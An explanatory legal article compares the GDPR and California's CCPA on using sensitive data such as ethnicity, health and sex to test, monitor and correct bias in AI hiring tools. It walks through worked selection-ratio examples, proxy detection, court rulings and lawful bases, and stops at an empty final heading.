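# GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act on sensitive personal data in fairness testing and model training

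## Why a test for bias needs data that privacy law restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its nearest American counterpart is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a state law that took effect in January 2020 and that voters strengthened by ballot measure later that year. Both laws give extra protection to information such as a person's ethnicity, religion or health. Organisations that build or use AI systems need the same information to test whether a system treats one ethnic or religious group worse than another.

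A firm that hires in Amsterdam and Los Angeles might use the same AI tool to score applications in both cities, and interview everyone above a cut-off. The firm wants to know whether the tool disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnicity. Ethnicity is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which discrimination law forbids unfavourable treatment. But van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that an employer may not know its applicants' ethnicity, and that the GDPR in principle bans employers from collecting it.

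### One test, worked through

Suppose 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. The tool selects 500 from A and 400 from B, so the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a selection ratio of 0.80, so a B applicant had four fifths of an A applicant's chance. At A's rate, another 100 B applicants would have reached an interview. But the firm may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Without that information, it can calculate only the overall selection rate, 900 out of 2,000.

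A ratio of 0.80 is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US federal agencies issued in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four fifths generally does not. The ratio in the example is exactly four fifths, a case this wording does not cover. If the firm had selected one fewer B applicant, the ratio would have been 0.798, which is below the threshold.

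The guidelines allow exceptions to that cut-off. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. If the tool really selected both groups at the same rate, a ten-point gap among 2,000 people would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.73 to 0.88, so the data show a real difference but do not establish whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. With ten applicants in each group and five and four selected, the ratio is again 0.80, but the gap is one person. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to fixed cut-offs because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a hypothesis test that adapts to the size of the group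 instead.

A reliable gap still has more than one possible cause. Suppose the tool favours applicants with a driving licence, selecting 70 per cent of those who have one and 20 per cent of those who do not, whatever their group. If 600 of 1,000 A applicants and 400 of 1,000 B applicants hold a licence, the tool selects 500 from A (420 plus 80) and 400 from B (280 plus 120). These are the same totals as before, although the tool treated licence holders from both groups alike. Favouring licence holders may be justified for a delivery job, but for a desk job it looks like an arbitrary barrier that falls harder on B. The ratio is the same in both cases. Totals can also match when treatment differs because, as Ferrara notes, a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another.

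A neutral-looking practice that falls harder on a protected group is said to have a disparate impact in the United States and to be indirect discrimination in Europe. In both places, the employer can try to justify the practice. US federal guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, broadly by showing that it measures something the job requires. California's regulations make such a practice unlawful unless it is job-related (Fair Employment & Housing Council, 2017). EU law allows it if the employer pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. How much weight a fairness metric should carry in that assessment remains controversial (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*).

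The four-fifths rule is losing its federal standing. The federal personnel office, OPM, struck the guidelines that contain it from its own rules after Justice Department lawyers concluded, in an opinion of 9 June 2026, that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote does not repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind federal disparate-impact claims, and California separately adopted the guidelines in its 2017 text. The Los Angeles office therefore still has reason to calculate the ratio.

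### Why deleting the ethnicity column does not help

Even if the firm withholds ethnicity from the tool, other inputs still carry that information. A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature that predicts a protected attribute, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples. A model trained on past hiring decisions that disfavoured group B can reproduce the pattern through postcodes without being given anyone's ethnicity.

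Van Bekkum uses a fictional example, modelled on a real Dutch audit, in which a government body looks for students who falsely claim the higher grant for living away from home. Its system uses type of education, age and distance from the parental home, none of which directly reveals ethnicity. To find out whether these factors act as proxies for ethnicity, the body must collect the students' ethnicity and then correlate each factor with it, or try to predict it from all three together.

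Trying to predict the protected characteristic from the other data matters because a simple correlation can miss a proxy. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) uses a common definition of *proxy information*, data that correlate highly with a protected characteristic. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 B applicants, and no A applicants, list a particular language school on their CVs. The correlation between listing the school and belonging to B is only 0.16, which a reviewer might well overlook. Yet everyone who lists the school belongs to B, and a flexible model can mark all 50 down. Features that reveal little individually can also reveal group membership when combined.

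Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore looks for the most revealing value of each feature. For every value or range, the test computes the share of people who belong to the group, and it flags the feature if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

T = kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. The number k, a Bayes factor, is how many times more likely a group member is than a non-member to have that value. In the example π is 0.5, so a firm that sets k at 9 flags a postcode when at least nine in ten of the applicants who live there belong to B. If B made up only 5 per cent of all applicants, the threshold for the same k would be 0.32. A single cut-off for all groups would miss proxies for small minorities. Sharma calculates that a cut-off of 0.95 requires a k of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3 per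 cent.

Every number in that calculation comes from counting group members, so somebody has to know who belongs to each group. Where lenders lack the labels, Sharma's method accepts estimates of ethnicity from names and addresses, then lowers the threshold because the estimates obscure the pattern. Other techniques keep the labels with a neutral third party. In *Fairness versus Privacy*, Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet argue that such alternatives reduce the use of sensitive data but don't remove the need for it, since researchers must check the methods against real data. Van Bekkum, however, says an audit without sensitive data may be enough to show a disadvantage for a broad, unprotected group, such as migrants in general, but not for a specific ethnicity.

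### Four uses that the law treats differently

"Using ethnicity data for fairness" covers several activities, and a permission for one may not extend to another.

Fairness testing compares a tool's results across groups before release. The firm runs the tool on a fixed set of applications, matches the results to ethnicity labels that the tool never receives, and computes the ratio between groups. It can then delete the labels.

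Fairness monitoring repeats the comparison while the tool is in use. The mix of applicants changes, and the tool may change too, so last year's 0.80 may not hold this year. Monitoring therefore needs new labels for as long as the firm uses the tool. These come from applicants awaiting a decision, who could be harmed if the labels reach the wrong people.

Bias correction changes the data, the model or the decision rule to reduce a measured gap. Sharma's method trains an "adjuster" that alters a proxy feature so that it reveals less about group membership but keeps some of its power to predict the outcome. The method needs group labels to train the adjuster but not to score new applicants. A correction that applied a different cut-off to each group would need every applicant's ethnicity when the decision is made. It would also conflict with the rules against disparate treatment, the American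 term for using a protected attribute to make the decision itself. Not every proxy needs correction. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, and lenders keep them because reviewers have agreed that they are acceptable.

General model training aims to make the scores more accurate, not to measure bias. The firm, or the company that built the tool, trains it on thousands of old applications. These also contain sensitive facts, as when a CV mentions a church choir, a year of sick leave or a trade-union post. An exception that legislators wrote for fairness work does not cover this training, even if the same file would serve both purposes.

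### Two laws with opposite starting points

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Ethnicity also belongs to the special categories of data, which Article 9 bans organisations from processing unless a listed exception applies. A good motive is not a listed exception. The hiring firm must find both a lawful basis and an exception because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed. Explicit consent is one exception, though van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that a job applicant can give it freely. Specific legislation can also permit the processing, and since 27 July 2026 Article 4a of the EU's AI Act has contained such a permission for detecting and correcting bias.

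The California Consumer Privacy Act lets a business collect an applicant's ethnicity without first finding a legal ground, but the business must tell the applicant, at or before collection, what it collects and why. Its use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes or to compatible ones. The Act classes ethnicity as sensitive personal information, a category with extra protection, so the applicant has a "right to limit" and can tell the business to use the data only for certain purposes listed in the Act.

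If an applicant ignores the privacy notice, a firm in Amsterdam must leave that person's ethnicity out of the test unless an exception other than consent applies, while a firm in Los Angeles may include it. A Dutch audit is therefore more likely to have no ethnicity data at all, and a Californian one to lack it for some applicants, which can distort the result if the people who limit the use of their data differ from those who do not. American employment practice widens the contrast. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers were to keep records of their selection results by race, sex and ethnic group, and agencies could in some circumstances infer adverse impact from missing records. Federal policy has begun to move away from this. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop collecting annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966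 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reported that those figures were seldom enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators examined.

There are reasons for the European caution. People may feel uneasy when an organisation stores their religion or ethnicity, a breach could expose those details, and a firm could hoard such data on the pretext of auditing its AI. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who set out these objections before the AI Act supplied an exception, also noted that being allowed to collect the data does not guarantee that a firm can remove the bias it finds. They wrote that they had repeatedly changed their minds about whether an exception was wise, and they left the choice to politicians.

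### Who must comply, and who enforces

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whatever its size, including public authorities and charities. It covers processing in the context of an establishment in the EU, and processing by organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It binds both controllers and processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. Each member state has an independent supervisory authority, such as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in the Netherlands. For a breach of Article 6 or Article 9, the authority can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can complain to the authority, go to court and claim compensation.

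California's act is narrower than the GDPR. It applies to for-profit businesses that do business in the state and meet at least one of three tests: annual gross revenue above a threshold ($26.625 million in 2026); buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year; or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A city government or a charity in Los Angeles could use the same hiring tool without being subject to the act. A "consumer" is any California resident, and the act has fully covered job applicants and employees since January 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's Attorney General enforce the act, with penalties counted per violation. Individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches, so an applicant who objects to the use of her ethnicity in a fairness test must complain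 to the agency or the Attorney General.

The GDPR can cover applicants who live outside the EU. If the Amsterdam office runs a single test on applicants from both cities, it processes the Californians' data in the context of its own activities, so the GDPR applies to their records too.

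## Which protected attributes the two laws treat as sensitive

Discrimination law and privacy law protect overlapping but different sets of attributes. Neither the GDPR nor the California Consumer Privacy Act lists sex as sensitive, so the hiring firm faces fairly little legal trouble in checking whether its tool favours men over women. Both laws list ethnicity, which a firm can guess even if it never asks applicants. Much therefore depends on how far the lists cover inferred information as well as what applicants state about themselves.

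### The two lists

The first paragraph of Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely (a stored face template, for example), and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Member states can add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so a test for disability bias may face stricter rules in one EU country than in another.

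The Californian list is in section 1798.140(ae) of the state's Civil Code. In the version that AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) reproduces, sensitive personal information includes personal information that reveals a consumer's:

- passport, social security, driver's licence or state identification number
- account login or card number, together with the password or code that opens the account
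- precise geolocation, meaning a position within a circle of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) in radius
- racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, and citizenship or immigration status
- mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient
- genetic data
- neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system

The list also covers biometric information that a business processes to identify someone uniquely, and information it collects and analyses about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) add the personal information of anyone the business knows to be under 16.

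The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 947* (2023) added citizenship and immigration status to the state's list of sensitive data from 1 January 2024, and its *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) added neural data a year later. The list omits political opinions, which the GDPR protects. Article 9 of the GDPR does not mention passwords, card numbers or location, which California protects mainly because thieves and trackers can exploit them.

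| Attribute | Protected by the EU equality directives | Special-category data under Article 9(1) GDPR | Sensitive personal information in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data | Yes, as health information that the business collects and analyses |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the business collects and analyses it |
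| Sex | Yes | No | No |
| Age | Yes | No | Only if the business knows the person is under 16 |
| Nationality or immigration status | No | Not listed, though it may reveal ethnic origin | Yes, since 2024 |
| Union membership | No | Yes | Yes |

Van Bekkum counts six protected attributes in the EU's equality directives. Ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation are also special-category data under the GDPR, but age and sex are not. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, a Dutch article by van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), adds that age and sex might qualify in some circumstances under a broad reading of health, biometric or genetic data. For example, sex might qualify if an employer learned it from an applicant's DNA sample, but not if the applicant ticked a box on a form.

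The Amsterdam office therefore needs a lawful basis under Article 6 to run tests on sex and age, but no exception under Article 9. An audit of only those two attributes would miss a tool that treats men and women alike but marks down group B. It could not show whether the tool disadvantages women from group B in particular, because that comparison also requires data on ethnicity.

In Los Angeles, an adult's sex and age are still personal information because the CCPA's definition includes characteristics of protected classifications. The firm must give the usual notice, but the right to limit does not apply, so it can compute the ratio between men and women across all applicants who answered.

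Neither law's list of sensitive data names disability, but both cover it through health. The Californian definition is narrower because it includes only health information that the business both collects and analyses. A CV that mentions a year of sick leave may not meet that definition if the firm only stores it. Once the firm sorts applicants by disability to compare their selection rates, it is analysing health information, so the fairness test itself may make the data sensitive.

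### Data that reveal an attribute indirectly

Applicants seldom state their ethnicity on a CV, but they give their names, birthplaces and languages. Whether these details count as special-category data depends on three judgments of the EU Court of Justice.

The earliest judgment, C-184/20 of 1 August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their private interests. The state's ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The form had no field for sexual orientation, but readers could often deduce it from the partner's name. According to the text on BAILII, a free legal database, the Lithuanian court asked whether publishing such data amounted to processing special-category data.

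The ban in Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnicity or beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "revealing" fits information reached by deduction or cross-referencing, and that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. But it declined to treat the two groups differently. The GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health, so the difference in wording cannot be meaningful. A narrow reading would also defeat the article's purpose, which is to give stronger protection where processing can seriously intrude on private life. The Court concluded that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

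The ruling concerned sexual orientation. The argument for including indirect evidence is stronger for ethnicity, because the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the Court thought that word naturally covers deduction.

Under the GDPR, data can count as health data even if the inference about a person's health is uncertain. In C-21/23, decided on 4 October 2024, a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because he had not obtained the customers' consent to process health data. The Court classed the order details as health data, although the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying them for somebody else. It held that "a certain degree of probability" is enough, in a passage quoted in HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* explains that the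 order must allow a link between the product, its medical use and an identifiable person. The Court did not say what probability would be too low.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) in C-252/21 deals with datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta collecting data about people's visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their Facebook accounts. Some of those visits, such as to a dating site or a political party's site, might reveal sensitive information. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the processing allows such information to be revealed, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. It left the national court to decide whether Meta's data did so. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together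 and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's ban unless an exception applies.

Suppose that 40 of the firm's 2,000 CVs mention a church choir or a trade-union post. If applicants upload whole CVs, the firm receives these details with everything else and may need an Article 9 exception for the entire collection. An application form with fixed fields for qualifications, licences and past jobs would collect far fewer sensitive details, though the name of a past employer, such as a diocese, can still reveal one.

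HÄRTING, a German law firm, calls this line of cases an "extremely broad" reading of Article 9, and the criticism has some force. If fully extended, the reasoning could cover a birthplace, a dietary request or a first name, leaving very little personal data outside the special categories. Under recital 51 of the GDPR, however, photographs should not automatically count as special-category data, although a face often suggests ethnicity. The main limit the Court has set so far is that the data must allow the sensitive fact to be revealed in the case at hand.

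### Guessing ethnicity from a surname in Amsterdam

Suppose a firm has a table showing what share of people with each surname belong to group B. It looks up an applicant's surname, finds 0.7, and stores that number with her record for use in a fairness test.

In Amsterdam the stored number is special-category data because it relates to an identifiable applicant and expresses a probability about her ethnic origin. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reach the same result from the text of Article 9. They reason that because the ban covers data that reveal ethnicity, an organisation may not infer its applicants' ethnicity from their other personal data. After C-252/21, Article 9 applies even if the firm's guess is wrong or its motive is good, so the firm needs an exception.

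In marginal cases, the size of the share could matter. If half of all applicants belong to B, the firm learns nothing new from a surname with a share of 0.5, so that figure seems to reveal little or nothing. A share of 0.95 plainly reveals something. No court judgment sets the threshold between the two, and a firm that stored only the weak guesses would have no useful test anyway.

It is harder to say whether a surname alone is special-category data. The firm needs it to write to the applicant, but anyone who reads it might infer her origins. On the most literal reading of C-184/20, every list of names would then be special-category data. But the partner's name in that Lithuanian case usually revealed a person's sexual orientation, whereas many surnames are weak evidence of ethnicity. The more workable view is that Article 9 applies once the firm uses its table to infer ethnicity from the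 names, because that step produces the sensitive information. A cautious firm would not rely on this view for a list of highly distinctive names.

### The same guess in Los Angeles

The CCPA defines an inference as information, assumptions or conclusions derived from facts or other data. Inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer count as personal information. In a 2022 opinion, California's Attorney General concluded that this is true even when the inferences come from public sources.

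The firm would gain little by objecting that an estimate made for a single audit creates no profile, because the statute's general definition already covers any information that a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer.

Whether the guess is also *sensitive* depends on the word "reveals", which the statute does not define. The statute's wording suggests that inferences are included. The entry on neural data expressly excludes information that a business infers from other sources, which the legislature would hardly have needed to do if inferences never counted. The entry on ethnicity has no such exclusion. The Agency's regulations also give the example of geolocation that "may reveal" health information because it shows visits to healthcare providers, so the health information is inferred. The stored 0.7 is therefore probably sensitive personal information in Los Angeles too,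 and the applicant can limit its use, subject to an exemption for data that a business does not collect or process to infer characteristics.

California also excludes publicly available information from personal and sensitive information. The exclusion covers government records and information that the business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information that the consumer shared with someone without restricting the audience, if that person then made it available. It does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge.

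This exclusion used to be much narrower. The 2018 act exempted only government records, and only for uses compatible with the purpose for which the government kept them, according to *SB 435* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to narrow the exclusion. The 2020 ballot measure that created the category of sensitive information added the other two sources and dropped the compatibility condition. SB 435 would have ended the exclusion for sensitive information, but the bill changed over the following year. A committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), so the wide exclusion still stands.

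An applicant's open professional profile might state that she chairs a society of Filipino engineers. The Los Angeles office can copy that fact into its test without giving notice, and she has no right to limit its use. In Amsterdam the same fact remains special-category data. The GDPR has an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, but the firm would have to show that it applies. The Los Angeles test could still be skewed, because people who make their ethnicity public may fare differently from those who do not.

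Some restrictions still apply to a guess based on a surname, even when the surname comes from a public source. Her name may appear in a public record, but the firm's estimate of 0.7 does not. By the Attorney General's reasoning, that estimate is new information and part of the firm's file on her.

### Group labels without names

A firm can reduce the risk of holding ethnicity data by replacing each name with a code and storing the key separately. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. The coded file is still personal data for the firm, because the firm can use the key to identify the person in each row.

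An outside auditor who receives the file without the key is in a different position. The Court of Justice addressed that position on 4 September 2025 in C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key. The EU's data protection supervisor found that the Board should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

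The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. They may not be personal for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. The recipient's ability to identify people did not affect the Board's duty to inform them, because that duty arose when the Board collected the comments, and at that point the Board could identify every author. News reports emphasised different parts of the ruling. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that pseudonymised data can be personal in certain circumstances, while Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* reported that pseudonymisation can reduce the personal nature of data.

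For the hiring firm, a file with 2,000 codes, each with a group label and a yes or no for selection, is therefore special-category data. The file may not be personal data for the auditor, but adding dates of birth and postcodes would make it so, because the auditor could then match rows to people. In either case, the firm must tell applicants that an auditor will receive their data.

Destroying the key does not always make the file anonymous. If each row contains the tool's exact score, say 71.38, and the firm keeps those scores in its application records, it can still match most rows to applicants without the key. The firm would have to round or remove the scores as well. The final totals, 500 selected from A and 400 from B, identify nobody and fall outside the GDPR.

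The European Commission proposed in November 2025 adding the recipient-by-recipient test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Member states have resisted, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the Council's latest compromise text had deleted the change. Unless the legislators restore it, firms and auditors have to work from the judgment and the facts of each transfer.

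California's statute also distinguishes pseudonymised from deidentified information. Pseudonymised information can still be linked to a consumer through a key, so it remains personal information for a business that holds both. Deidentified information, which can no longer reasonably be linked to a consumer, falls outside the Act only if the business takes reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly commits to keeping the information deidentified, and contractually binds every recipient to the same rules. A California auditor that could not identify any applicant would therefore still hold personal information if it had not made that public commitment.

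## Why legitimate interests may not cover fairness monitoring

The Amsterdam office can identify the applicants in its own test file, even if it replaces their names with codes, so it needs a lawful basis for using that file. Many companies would choose legitimate interests, the basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It lets a controller process personal data without asking permission, for its own purposes or somebody else's, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh those purposes. Wery (2026) remarks in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that companies often seek consent by reflex, although it is hard to obtain and people can withdraw it.

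Legitimate interests alone cannot support a test for bias by ethnicity, however carefully the firm handles the data, though within limits it can support a test for bias by sex or age.

### Ethnicity data need two permissions

Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions to the ban on processing special-category data, and legitimate interests is not one of them. Suppose the firm keeps its ethnicity labels on an offline computer, shows them to one statistician and deletes them within a week, and the fairness test benefits the applicants whose data it uses. The firm might well pass the balancing test under Article 6, but the processing would still be unlawful because Article 9 has no such test.

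Lawyers used to disagree about whether a controller with an Article 9 exception also needs a lawful basis under Article 6. Some thought the exceptions replaced Article 6. The German law firm activeMind.legal sets out the opposing argument that recital 51 of the GDPR keeps the ordinary conditions for lawful processing in force alongside the special rules, and that a deeper intrusion needs more justification.

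The Court of Justice ruled on 21 December 2023, in C-667/21, that processing sensitive data requires both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, as the National Law Review reported. The case concerned the MDK, a German medical service that wrote reports for a health insurance fund on whether insured people were fit to work. After the MDK wrote a report on one of its own employees, he sued for damages, arguing that a different medical service should have written it so that his colleagues could not see his health data.

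The case concerned health data and the exception for occupational medicine, but the Court's reasoning applies generally because it treated Article 6 as a condition for all processing. If the firm finds an exception that lets it process ethnicity data, such as explicit consent or Article 4a of the AI Act, it must therefore also name an Article 6 basis, and that basis may be legitimate interests.

### The three-step test for sex and age

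Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so the firm needs only an Article 6 basis to test for bias on those traits, provided it builds the test file from form fields, not whole CVs.

The current guidance on legitimate interests is *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, adopted the final version on 10 November 2026. A controller must have a legitimate interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence. It must carry out and document this assessment before it starts processing the data.

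**A legitimate interest.** A controller's interest is the benefit it seeks, and its purpose is the specific reason it processes the data. The hiring firm's interest is to avoid unlawful discrimination, and its purpose is to calculate selection rates by sex and age. The interest is concrete because, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, an employer is liable for indirect discrimination even if it did not know that its AI system was discriminating.

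The firm's own supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, once held that only an interest laid down in law could be legitimate, and on that ground it fined the Dutch tennis association for selling members' details to sponsors. The Court of Justice rejected that reading in C-621/22, decided on 4 October 2024. An interest must not be contrary to law, but it does not have to be set out in a statute, and even a purely commercial interest can qualify, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024).

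The interest must also be clearly articulated and must exist when the data is processed. The EDPB's consultation draft of the same guidelines (2024) gives the examples of a neighbourhood watch group that wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society", which is too vague, and a newspaper that builds a database of former subscribers in case it ever launches a magazine. The hiring firm would make the same mistake as the newspaper if it collected applicants' ages now for a tool it might buy next year.

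A wish to make the labour market fairer does not easily qualify as a legitimate interest either. According to the draft, interests of the wider community mainly belong under legal obligation or public task, so a private firm has to point to its own interest or that of specific third parties. The applicants in the test are not third parties, because the GDPR's definition excludes the people whose data the controller processes. Their benefit from the test counts in the balancing of interests.

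**Necessity.** The firm has to ask whether it could reach its goal just as effectively by less intrusive means. The tennis association had trouble with this test because the Court observed that it could have told its members in advance and asked whether they wanted their details passed on. The hiring firm has a stronger case. Asking applicants for permission would be less intrusive but also less effective, because refusals could distort the ratio.

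Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. Age bands would usually work as well as exact dates of birth, and the statistician doesn't need names. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest that controllers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. Synthetic applications could show how the tool responds when a CV changes from a man's to a woman's, but not whether the women who actually applied fared worse.

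In the balancing test, the firm weighs its interest against the effects on applicants and what they could reasonably expect. Sex and age are less sensitive than health, and the firm uses them to produce totals, not to make decisions about individuals. But applicants depend on the firm for a job, and a leak of the labels to recruiters could harm them, most of all older applicants, whose age the recruiters might hold against them.

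The draft warns controllers, especially employers, not to assume that everyone affected has the same interests. Most applicants may welcome a check for sex bias, but someone who has changed their legal sex may have good reason not to want the firm to analyse that field. A privacy notice also does not settle what people can expect. Applicants would probably not be surprised that an employer checks its own hiring for bias, but they might be surprised that the tool's vendor had merged their records with records from fifty other employers.

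The final guidelines make the balancing test easier for the controller to pass. Under the draft, safeguards that the GDPR already requires, such as keeping the labels secure and collecting no more than necessary, did not count as mitigating measures. Wery reports that they now count, as do the benefits of the processing, and that some legitimate interests weigh more than others. A check against unlawful discrimination ought to weigh more than advertising. Wery considers it unsettled how far an authority may replace a controller's reasonable judgment with its own.

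The European Commission has also proposed a separate GDPR article on legitimate interests for AI. Controllers can already use this basis in some cases to develop and deploy AI systems, according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*.

### How much data, and for how long

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the principle of data minimisation, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Data that are too few to answer the question are not adequate, so the principle is not an instruction to collect as little as possible, though people often read it that way. A firm that collects too little data intrudes on its applicants without getting an answer.

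Suppose the tool selects half of the men and 40 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.80. The precision of that figure depends on how many people the firm includes:

| Men and women in the test | Ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 400 of each | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 |

With 100 men and 100 women, the data are consistent with equal treatment, so the firm would hold 200 people's records and learn little. With 400 of each, it could be fairly sure that the gap is real. It would then need a reason to process the other 1,200 records, which could be to compare subgroups. If one woman in ten is over 55, the firm needs all 1,000 women's records to have 100 in that subgroup.

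Companies that run such systems have the same concern. For *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), He, Baranowska and colleagues worked with InfoJobs, a recruitment platform with more than ten million candidates. The industry partners wanted a recommended minimum number of candidates per job offer or per group, because figures from small groups are mostly noise.

The GDPR's requirement that data be adequate affects how much data a firm may use for a purpose that already has a lawful basis, but it cannot create that basis. A firm with no Article 9 exception cannot justify collecting ethnicity data by arguing that its fairness test would be inadequate without it.

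Legitimate interests may also fail to cover monitoring that has no end date. The interest must still exist each time the firm collects new labels, and nobody can check whether the data are necessary if the plan is to monitor "for as long as it may be useful". In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice held that data minimisation rules out using personal data for targeted advertising without any limit in time or distinction by type. Fairness monitoring uses far less data and does more for the people concerned, but the objection to an unlimited period still applies.

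Under a defensible plan, the firm would compute the ratio every quarter, delete the labels once it has checked the totals, review the plan each year, and end the monitoring when it stops using the tool. If eight quarters passed without a gap and neither the tool nor the mix of applicants had changed, the firm might have to test less often.

### Reusing data the firm already holds

The firm probably already has its applicants' dates of birth from the application form. Under Article 5(1)(b), it may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. If neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, Article 6(4) requires the firm to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

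A fairness test does well on these criteria. The firm collected the data to select candidates and is now checking whether it selected them properly. The test has no direct consequences for past applicants, and the firm can pseudonymise the data.

The closest judgment is C-77/21 of 20 October 2022. After a server failure, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' data into a test database and left it there for about a year and a half, until an ethical hacker gained access. The Court accepted that a company may reuse customer data to run tests and correct errors if this is compatible with the original purpose, and it saw a link between such tests and the service customers had paid for. But it held that the company could not keep the test database longer than the tests required.

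Another route is Article 5(1)(b), under which further processing for statistical purposes, with proper safeguards, is not incompatible with the original purpose. Recital 162 describes a statistical purpose as one whose results are aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. A table of selection rates fits that description, but no longer does if the firm also uses the same file to find women whom the tool wrongly rejected and invite them to interview, even if they would welcome the invitation.

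Even if the reuse is compatible, it may need a lawful basis of its own. Recital 50 suggests that the basis for the original collection is enough, but the EDPB's draft, citing the Court, requires each purpose to fall within one of the cases in Article 6. A cautious firm would document both the compatibility and a legitimate-interests assessment. Under Article 13(3), the firm must also tell applicants about the new purpose before the reuse starts.

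The Article 9 ban still applies when a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. A firm that recorded an applicant's disability to arrange a wheelchair-accessible interview still needs an exception to use that record in a test for disability bias.

### When applicants object

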